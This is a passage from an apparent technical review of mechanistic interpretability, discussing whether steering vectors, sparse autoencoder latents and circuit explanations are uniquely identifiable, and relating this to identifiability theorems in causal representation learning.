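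| Direction | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 5, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| (1, 2, 7) | 1 | 2 |

All three directions have the same effect in context 1. In context 2, (1, 5, 0) has a different effect from the other two, because the difference between (1, 5, 0) and (1, 2, 0) is (0, 3, 0), which is in the null space of context 1 but not of context 2. The directions (1, 2, 7) and (1, 2, 0) have the same effect in both contexts because their difference, (0, 0, 7), is in both null spaces.

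Across any number of contexts, directions v and w have the same first-order effects exactly when J_c (w − v) = 0 for every context c, where J_c is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the activations. Small interventions can uniquely identify a direction only if no nonzero vector is in the null space of every J_c. Adding a context helps only if some direction with no first-order effect in the earlier contexts has one in the new context.

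The definition of a profile requires comparing only directions of the same length, but different directions can still have the same effects under this requirement. For example, (1, 2, 7) and (1, 2, −7) have the same length and the same effects. The requirement does rule out the pair in the table, because (1, 2, 7) is longer than (1, 2, 0), and shortening it to the same length would shrink its effects to about 30% of their size.

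Larger interventions can sometimes distinguish directions that small ones cannot. Suppose the third coordinate, z, is 0 in both contexts, and a later neuron adds ReLU(z − 5) to the readout. Small changes in z still have no effect, so the Jacobians are the same as before. But adding the full vector (1, 2, 7) raises the readout by 2 more than adding (1, 2, 0) does.

### An argument that steering vectors are not unique

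Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering cannot show which direction represents a concept. Their Proposition 1 states that for any steering vector v, infinitely many vectors that are not multiples of v have the same first-order effects. They prove this by taking a nonzero vector from the null space of the Jacobian and adding different multiples of it to v.

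This works for a single prompt, but Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they produce the same outputs on every prompt. The vector n would then have to be in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. In their proof, they treat the null space as if all prompts shared it, and then state the result for all prompts. In an appendix, they derive the stricter condition and argue that the null spaces coincide because the outputs for all prompts depend on the same few dimensions. They illustrate this with a diagram in which these are 139 dimensions of a Qwen model. Their experiments did not measure whether this holds for real prompts.

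Even in a single context, the Jacobian may have no null space apart from the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath put a typical vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens and a typical activation at 2,000 to 8,000 dimensions, so the Jacobian has far more rows than columns and its rank can equal the full dimension of the activation space. They illustrate their argument with three coordinates and two outputs, which guarantees a nonzero null space because there are fewer outputs than coordinates. A language model has more outputs than coordinates, and its residual stream has no bottleneck like the one after the MLP neurons in GPT-2 small.

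Some models have a direction with no effect in any context. In GPT-2, every component that reads the residual stream does so through LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. Adding the same number to every coordinate therefore has no effect. Llama and Qwen models rescale the residual stream without subtracting the average, so this argument does not apply to them.

The weaker claim that the network responds very faintly to most directions would be enough for most practical purposes, because adding those directions to a steering vector would have effects too small to notice. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions matter in a Llama model, and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in a Qwen model. But they calculated these numbers from how activations vary across 200 prompts rather than from the Jacobian, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether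 the two agree.

A direction can affect the output even if the activations don't vary along it. In the earlier example of network A, the activations never vary along (1, −1), yet adding (1, −1) raises the output by 3. The small number of prompts also limits the estimate. If each prompt contributed one activation, as the paper's definitions suggest, the activations could vary along at most 199 dimensions. The method would then have classed at least 95% of the Llama model's dimensions as irrelevant, regardless of what the later layers did with them.

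### What the steering experiments measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their claim on five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they built a steering vector v by averaging the difference between activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector, using automatic classifiers to score the models' responses to 100 new prompts.

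The study measured differences in Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. If the vectors had identical effects and the two sets of 100 texts were independent, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.11. The random vectors therefore made little or no detectable difference.

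This is weak evidence of a large null space because the random vectors may have been very short compared with v. They had length 1, and the paper does not give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would change its direction by less than 6°. The plateaus around real activations also make it unsurprising that a small random change has little effect.

A better test, in an appendix, made the perpendicular vector as long as v and measured the distance between logits. Adding this vector changed the logits 85 to 105% as much as adding v did in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as much in Llama. A vector in the null space would have barely changed them.

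Venkatesh and Kurapath focus on a different comparison from the same test. Adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 27 to 53% less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v removes v's effect and also adds the random vector's. If these two effects are equally large and perpendicular, the replacement changes the logits √2 times as much as the addition does. The addition would then change the logits 29% less even if the network were just as sensitive to the added vector as to v. All five results for Qwen are within a few percentage points of 29%.

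Similar trait scores are also informative only if v itself changed the scores substantially. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering reliably had the intended effect, and they plot the scores at several strengths, but they do not report the change from unsteered text in Cohen's d. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether two vectors had the same strong effect or both had almost none.

This problem is most serious in their second experiment, which compared v with the direction along which the same activations varied most. The cosine similarities between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but no difference in scores exceeded about 0.25. The lowest similarity, −0.54, was for sentiment in Llama, where Cohen's d was 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe these two vectors as nearly opposite with equivalent effects, although the angle between them is only about 123°.

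But a direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, since activations vary just as much along −w as along w. If these vectors strongly affected the traits, some of the ten should have pushed the scores the wrong way and produced a large difference, but none did. Unless the researchers chose the signs to suit the traits, this suggests neither kind of vector moved the scores much.

The differences were larger in other tests. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average Cohen's d was between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test that varied the topic and genre of the prompts, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these high values to greater variance in the classifier scores, but greater variance would normally lower Cohen's d, which is divided by the standard deviation.

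Their broader conclusion still holds for coarse readouts, as counting dimensions shows. A trait score is one number per prompt, so 100 prompts give a Jacobian with 100 rows. Steering within a subspace of at least 3,996 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions therefore has no first-order effect on any of the measured scores, assuming that the average score changes smoothly with the steering vector. The logits for the same prompts would provide millions of rows and might leave no such subspace. This also makes the hundreds of perpendicular "write code" vectors less puzzling, because a readout that records only whether the model wrote code could not distinguish them even if their effects on the logits were quite different.

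### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Researchers who compare SAEs usually match latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, but this can differ from the similarity of their effects. In the three-coordinate example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 5, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 but different effects, while (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 7) have a cosine similarity of 0.30 and the same effects. A threshold of 0.7, common in this research, would match only the first pair.

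By this measure, SAEs often differ. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

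Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same MLP with different random seeds learn partly different latents. In the small language model Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each shared only 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs with more latents overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did.

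At least one of the unmatched latents was interpretable. It was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict its activity with about 87% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

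Low overlap between seeds can also mean that training stopped too early. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares stability scores with those of random dictionaries. When computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds is still within 1.5% of the random value. But more training does not seem to remove the disagreement entirely. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the share of latents that almost never reappeared under another seed levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

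### Dictionaries of different sizes

Another kind of disagreement arises between dictionaries of different sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness with eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

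SAE stitching inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Inserting a latent whose cosine similarity with every existing latent was below 0.7 usually reduced the reconstruction error, because it added information the smaller SAE had missed. Inserting a latent that was more similar to an existing one usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. Replacing the existing latents with their counterparts from the larger SAE generally reduced the error.

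To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the larger SAEs. It rewrote each direction as a combination of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein, for example, combined entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the entries, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The combinations explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

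Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain such combinations. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with one of each. A larger dictionary might have a separate latent for each of the nine combinations, which is sparser because each object needs only one.

The example also shows why comparing the interventional profiles of latents one by one can miss that a latent in one dictionary is equivalent, in a given context, to a pair in another. Suppose the small dictionary represents blue by (1, 0) and square by (0, 1), while the large one has a "blue square" latent with the direction (1, 1)/√2. On the activation (1, 1), removing the "blue square" latent has exactly the same effect as removing the blue and square latents together, but removing either of those alone has a different effect.

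Leask and colleagues judged their replacements by reconstruction error, which does not show whether the network responds to them as it does to the originals. A small error along a direction to which later layers are very sensitive could change the output more than a larger error elsewhere. A readable decomposition also does not show that the network uses the parts. One would have to test whether removing the "scientist" part of the Einstein direction changes the predictions that depend on his being a scientist but not those about Germany.

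### Whether unmatched latents have different effects

Dictionaries that share few latents can still perform similarly in tests that involve interventions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with references trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet reconstruction at these smaller amounts was close to the reference's.

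Scores were also similar on a test that removes the latents associated with one class of text and checks whether the classifier for that class becomes less accurate while the others do not. Scores on RAVEL, the benchmark of attribute swaps, varied more but did not consistently improve with more data. These tests select suitable latents from each dictionary separately, so they show that both dictionaries contain latents that work for these tasks, but they do not compare the effects of one latent with those of another.

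Gerasimov and colleagues came closer to comparing effects by measuring how much the network depends on latents that don't reappear in SAEs trained with other seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent from one SAE as reappearing in another if the other SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

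They then removed groups of latents from the reconstruction and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. Unstable latents are active less often, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. Removing these still had little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's next-token predictions, while removing the stable latents did much more damage. Most of what this layer contributes therefore depends on latents that different seeds reproduce.

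The experiment shows that removing unstable latents does little harm overall, but not that any two of them are interchangeable. Two unstable latents from different SAEs might both barely change the average prediction while promoting entirely different words. A latent could also matter a great deal on a few kinds of text and still have little effect on average.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents are often different ways of dividing the same region of activation space. In a synthetic test, they built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had found the plane, but their latents pointed in different directions within it.

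Similarly, in GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted well for those of other SAEs. The unstable latents spanned a smaller space than the stable ones, but its effective dimension was still around 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so some overlap is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that their explanation covers every unstable latent.

If two dictionaries divide up the same plane differently, their latents generally have different effects. Suppose dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B has (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both can reconstruct the activation (1, 1) exactly, A with the values 1 and 1, and B with 1.4 and 0.2. If the output equals the first coordinate, removing each latent changes it as follows:

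| Removed | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| First latent | −1 | −1.12 |
| Second latent | 0 | +0.12 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct this activation equally well, and removing everything in the plane has the same effect with either one. Removing one latent at a time can distinguish them, and in this example it favours A, because one of A's latents carries everything the output depends on and the other carries none of it. Seeds can therefore disagree because the SAE objective ignores effects, so their disagreement is not evidence of a null space in the network. When that is the cause, interventions could help choose between the dictionaries.

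### Matching latents by their effects

Direct comparisons of effects are still rare. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 submission that uses ablation and substitution to evaluate methods for matching latents between seeds.

In a substitution test, a researcher removes one latent's contribution and inserts the contribution of its proposed match. Let latent i have the value fᵢ(h) and direction dᵢ, and let latent j from another SAE have the value gⱼ(h) and direction uⱼ. The edited activation is

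h′ = h − fᵢ(h) dᵢ + gⱼ(h) uⱼ

If substituting latent j for latent i leaves the output the same, j makes up for the loss of i in that context. The contexts should include some where only one of the latents is active, since latents with similar directions can activate on different inputs. Testing many contexts also guards against a match that depends on the null space of a single context.

The substitution test needs a baseline in which the latent is removed without being replaced. If removing latent i changes the logits by 2 and replacing it with latent j changes them by only 0.2, then j reproduces most of i's effect. If both edits change the logits by 0.2, the substitution may have succeeded only because i had little effect. Many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 could pass the test for this reason.

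## Which assumptions make a set of features unique

An explanation of how a network performs a task usually names several features and describes how the network computes each one from the others. Such an explanation must meet more requirements than a single feature does, but in very small networks, where researchers can check every possibility, more than one explanation still meets them all.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

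For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks to compute simple logical functions. Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to state which logic gates the network uses and which neurons carry them out. The researchers searched in two ways:

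- **Circuit first:** They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still gave the right answers on its own. They then looked for ways to assign a gate to every remaining neuron that agreed with its activations.
- **Algorithm first:** They wrote down a combination of gates that computes XOR and looked for sets of neurons where every swap had the predicted effect (an IIA of 100%).

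An even smaller network shows how one neuron can fit two logic gates. Let s be the sum of the two inputs. The hidden neurons compute n₁ = s and n₂ = ReLU(2s − 1). The output is 3n₁ − 2n₂, and any value above ½ counts as 1.

| Inputs equal to 1 | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each neuron represents OR if we treat its middle value as "on", and AND if we treat that value as "off". We can interpret n₁ as OR and n₂ as AND, and describe the output as "n₁ and not n₂". We can also swap their roles and describe the output as "n₂ and not n₁". Both explanations fit every ordinary input.

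A swap can distinguish the two explanations. If the inputs are (0, 0) and we set n₂ to the value it has on (1, 0), the output is −2, which counts as 0. The first explanation predicts 0, but the second predicts 1. The first also predicts the correct output for every other swap between these inputs, so interventions rule out only the second.

They were less decisive in the network that Méloux and colleagues trained. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. For the algorithm-first search, the researchers tested only two of the 56 candidate XOR algorithms. Both had perfect IIA, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network, not counting narrower versions of the same placement. Most of these explanations conflict, because they name different gates or put the same gates in different neurons.

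As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers considered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

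Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. But a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of this ambiguity comes from the tests. A circuit passed if its yes-or-no answers were right, even if its output values differed from the full network's. A coarse readout lets more candidates pass, as with trait scores for steering vectors. A circuit that works alone also may not be what the intact network relies on, since the network could use several such circuits together. Language models offer far richer readouts and more varied inputs, which would rule out many candidates. But nobody can list all the candidates in a language model, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks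 the problem disappears in larger models to show why.

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because it has one more node. A smaller circuit is easier to understand, but its size is not evidence that the network uses it.

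### Matching almost any algorithm

The number of valid explanations also depends on how a researcher reads variables out of the activations. DAS, which learns a subspace from swaps, considers only linear subspaces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without this restriction.

They use an alignment map φ, a function that converts an activation into an equally long list of new coordinates and can be reversed. To swap a variable, a researcher converts the base and source activations, copies the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. In ordinary DAS, φ is a rotation or reflection. Their Theorem 1 allows any reversible function and makes five assumptions:

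1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map with perfect IIA. This result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions, as the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers shows. The hypothesis was that the network first computes S = a + b. Let φ convert each activation into a label made up of the value of S and a code for the whole input. The label for the base input (1, 2, 3) then contains S = 3 and the code for (1, 2, 3).

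Copying S from the source input (4, 5, 6) changes the first part of the label to 9. No ordinary input has this new label, because 1 + 2 is not 9. The reverse map can therefore send the label to any unused activation, including one that makes the later layers output 12, as the hypothesis predicts. A map that does this for every pair of inputs passes every test, even if the network never computes a + b. Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting.

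The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, so the paper also reports experiments. In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" matched the answer to "are the last two equal?". The hypothesis that the network computes the two equalities separately fitted almost perfectly in every layer with nonlinear maps, but with linear maps it fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the type of map.

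The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights. These networks had not learned the task, so the map itself must have performed much of the computation. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that the network solves the task.

The hypothesis that the network copies the first vector was harder to match. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map, although Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger nonlinear map would have succeeded.

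The results were more striking in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. For the John and Mary task, the hypothesis had a single variable, the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached nearly perfect IIA in randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

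These maps failed on names that were not in their training data, so testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised its examples. This test is not a complete safeguard, because the dormant pathway in GPT-2 small also worked on new names.

### Whether to restrict the map

A linear map can do less computation of its own than a nonlinear one, so its success is better evidence about the network. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose as the model got better at the task and came close to 100% only by the end of training. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear representations but say they cannot make the argument formal. The linear maps' IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

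Restricting the search to linear maps also means missing any variables that a network represents nonlinearly, and the evidence suggests that some exist. A search over nonlinear maps would find them, but it would also find variables that the network does not compute. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and researchers who used probes had faced it before. They tried penalising complex probes and checking how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, but never agreed on a solution.

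Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of map case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to expect linear features. That reason must be independent of how well the map works. Researchers can at least repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the same kind of map works equally well there, its success is not evidence of what the network learned.

### Accepting more than one explanation

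A unique explanation may not be necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to predict or control a network could similarly accept any explanation that lets them do so.

The comparison holds only if the explanations match on everything that matters for the purpose. The two accounts of the small XOR network gave the same results for all ordinary inputs but different results for a swap, so they are interchangeable for predicting the network's normal outputs but not for choosing an intervention.

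Another option is to ask whether two models work in the same way, without first deciding what that way is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they take two models and do the following:

1. Create variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for the task. These changes should leave the interpretation the same.
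2. Check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other.
3. Repeat this many times, starting from each model equally often.

If the models share an interpretation, a model's own variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer, and 0.2 if it is closer 90% of the time.

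Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose interpretations they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, built transformers that run them, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count duplicates. Pairs of models that ran the same program had high scores, pairs that ran different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01.

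They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the John and Mary task. Earlier research had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, compared with 0.13 between families. These scores agree with the earlier research, but the two families also differ in architecture and training data, which could have lowered the score between them.

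The method only partly avoids the problem of choosing among explanations. It needs a circuit to start from, and Sun and Toneva took theirs from earlier work. Their definition of equivalence also depends on which maps between a circuit and an interpretation are allowed. They note that Sutter and colleagues' result implies that if every map were allowed, almost any circuit would count as implementing almost any interpretation.

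### Recovering two hidden variables

Interventions can make variables unique under stronger assumptions. The best-known results come from causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the hidden variables behind data. Suppose each image in a collection shows a ball, and the hidden variables z₁ and z₂ are its horizontal and vertical positions. An unknown mixing function g turns them into an image:

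x = g(z₁, z₂)

A learner is given only the images. It can train an encoder to compute two numbers from each image and a decoder to rebuild the image from them, much as an SAE rebuilds an activation. But good reconstruction does not show that the numbers are z₁ and z₂, because the decoder could work just as well with z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, which also determine both positions.

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, solve this problem in two steps. They first assume that g is a polynomial and make the learned decoder a polynomial of the same degree. To see why this helps, suppose there is only one hidden variable z, the degree is two, and the encoder recovers some number u. Both decoders must produce the same images, which requires u and u² each to be a polynomial in z of degree two at most. If u contained z², then u² would contain z⁴. So u can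 only be a multiple of z plus a constant. With two hidden variables, the same reasoning gives

u = αz₁ + βz₂ + c

for each recovered number u.

In the second step, the learner receives another set of images in which an intervention has fixed z₂ at a single value, say 5, while z₁ still varies. The encoder must now make one of its numbers, u, constant across this set. In these images u = αz₁ + 5β + c, which is constant only if α = 0, so the recovered number is βz₂ + c.

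For example, if z₂ stays at 5 while z₁ goes from 1 to 3, the sum z₁ + z₂ goes from 6 to 8, so the learner rejects it. The learner accepts 2z₂ + 1 because it stays at 11. It can recover z₁ in the same way from another set of images in which z₁ is fixed. The data can't distinguish z₂ from 2z₂ + 1 or show which variable should come first, so the two variables are identifiable up to order, scale and a constant shift.

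The theorem requires that g never turns two different settings of the variables into the same image. The variables must also vary freely enough to fill a solid region, not just a line or a surface, and when the intervention fixes one variable, the others must still fill a solid region in their own space. Beyond this, the theorem assumes nothing about how the variables are distributed or which variables cause which. The learner does not need to know which variable the intervention fixed, or at what value.

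If g is smooth but not a polynomial, the recovery is only approximate and requires fixing each variable at many values. Weaker interventions that do not fix a variable can leave it mixed with a few others.

### More general mixing and weaker interventions

A different argument works for any smooth, reversible mixing function. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues consider perfect interventions. These cut a variable off from its causes and give it a new distribution, but need not fix its value.

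Suppose z₁ causes z₂, and an intervention changes the probability density of z₁ from p(z₁) to p̃(z₁). Let u₁ and u₂ be the learned variables, and let the density of u₁ change from q(u₁) to q̃(u₁) at the same time. Converting densities from one set of variables to the other introduces a factor that depends on the mixing. Because the mixing is the same before and after the intervention, this factor cancels when one divides the new density by the old:

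q̃(u₁) / q(u₁) = p̃(z₁) / p(z₁)

The left side does not depend on u₂, so the right side cannot either. If the ratio on the right always rises or always falls as z₁ increases, each value of the ratio corresponds to one value of z₁. Therefore z₁ cannot depend on u₂, and u₁ must be a rescaled version of z₁. The rescaling can be nonlinear, such as z₁ + z₁³. A similar argument recovers z₂.

For two variables, the theorem requires one dataset without an intervention and, for each variable, one dataset with a perfect intervention on that variable. It also assumes that the distributions before and after the interventions are not matched to each other by an unlikely coincidence. Without this assumption, a learner could assign the interventions to the wrong variables and still fit the data.

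With more than two variables, the theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each one. The learner must know the number of variables and which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same variable. The conditions also include faithfulness, which rules out causal influences that cancel exactly. Together, the conditions determine the variables, up to order and rescaling, and the graph of which causes which. Further interventions of this kind provably cannot remove the remaining ambiguity.

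Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, drop two of these requirements. If the learner also has data without interventions, it does not need to know which datasets form a pair, and the proof does not assume faithfulness. They also compare earlier theorems, which show a trade-off between assumptions and interventions. For instance, if the mixing and the causal relations are both linear with normally distributed noise, one perfect intervention per variable is enough, but soft interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes without cutting it off from them, are not.

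Soft interventions can still reveal the causal graph and some individual variables if they are varied enough. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows soft interventions that change several unknown variables at once. One version of its theorem assumes that each variable is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. The learner can then recover the full causal graph, but each variable may remain mixed with its "surrounding parents", which are those of its direct causes that also directly cause everything it directly affects. If z₁ causes z₂ and z₂ causes nothing, z₁ is a surrounding parent of z₂. The learner can recover z₁ by itself, but what it recovers as z₂ may be a mixture of both. Even with only these two variables, the theorem requires at least eight datasets that differ in the right ways.

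### Editing activations is a different problem

In these theorems, an intervention changes a hidden variable before the mixing function produces the data. Ablating a feature in a language model changes the activation itself, after the network has computed it, so ablating each feature does not count as intervening on each variable.

The difference matters if the mixing is nonlinear. Suppose two variables produce the activation

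g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂)

With z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, the activation is (3, 1, 3). Raising z₂ to 2 gives (3, 2, 6). Adding the direction (0, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 3), which no values of z₁ and z₂ produce. The edit changes the coordinate that equals z₂ but omits the effect that changing z₂ has on the third coordinate.

A researcher also has to choose a direction or latent before ablating it, whereas the learner in the theorems can receive data from an intervention on an unknown variable and use the data to find that variable. Repeating an ablation over more prompts gives a more complete profile of the chosen candidate, but it does not provide data from interventions on unknown variables.

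The theorems assume that true hidden variables exist and generated the data. Interpretability researchers can compute the effect of any edit, but they lack a set of such variables to recover. Joshi and colleagues point out that interpretability has no true concept labels that could serve as these variables.

Superposition could also violate the theorems' requirement that the mixing function be reversible, because different combinations of features could produce the same activation. Sparsity can make most combinations distinguishable, but it conflicts with other assumptions. Features that are usually zero and rarely active together do not fill the solid region that Ahuja and colleagues require. They also lack a smooth density that is positive for every combination of values, which the more general theorems assume.

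Changing the text is closer to intervening on a hidden variable. A researcher could collect activations for texts that vary in topic but not in sentiment. However, keeping sentiment exactly fixed is much harder than fixing the height of a ball, and replacing one word can change a sentence's tone, grammar and topic at once.

### A bridge between the two fields

Joshi and colleagues propose using the logic of these theorems without assuming that a network contains one true set of variables. They say researchers should state the quantity they want to know, the interventions they can perform, and the equivalence class of answers that the results leave open. A result is then unique only relative to those interventions. They add that a claim can exceed its evidence either because the evidence is of the wrong type, such as a correlation offered as proof of an effect, or because it is of the right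 type but fits several answers.

They give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi developed earlier with other colleagues. These learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the concepts vary in enough combinations, the method recovers them up to order and scale.

Suppose a change of sentiment moves the activation by (1, 0) and a change of topic moves it by (0.6, 0.8). If some pairs of inputs differ only in sentiment and others only in topic, the differences lie along two separate lines, and a sparse code can give each line its own latent. If every pair changes both by the same amount, all the differences lie along (1.6, 0.8), and no method could separate the two directions using this data alone. A researcher could learn from the theorem to add pairs in which one concept changes without the other, but the theorem would not show that the network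 uses either direction.

How precisely the variables must be identified depends on their use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting texts into two classes only requires knowing the variables up to any reversible linear mixture, because a linear classifier can adapt to the mixture. Steering may require only the subspace that contains a concept, but editing a single fact requires separating the individual variables.

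Researchers could skip the theory and judge methods by whether they work on practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They cite probes on SAE latents that fail when the data changes. This is a good reason to ask what a test rules out, but researchers can often find that out by testing on more varied data, without proving a theorem.

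They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. The figure depends on how one reads common verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may not mean causally.

This connection is so far mostly a proposal. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question which equivalence class is the weakest that suffices for reliable steering or editing, and they do not prove that ablations, steering or swaps alone make a language model's features unique. The table below compares the assumptions behind the existing results.

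| Assumptions | What they make unique | Can researchers check them in a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation must pass every swap, with a variable assigned to each set of neurons | Often nothing, even in tiny networks | They can test swaps, but cannot list all the rival explanations |
| The map from activations to variables can be any reversible function | Nothing, because almost any algorithm fits | They can expose some bad maps with new inputs and untrained models |
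| The map is linear | Fewer explanations fit, but not necessarily one | Only partly, because a good linear fit does not rule out nonlinear features |
| The circuits are known, and linear similarity is a good measure | Whether two models share an interpretation, but not what it is | They can measure similarity, but the circuits may not be unique |
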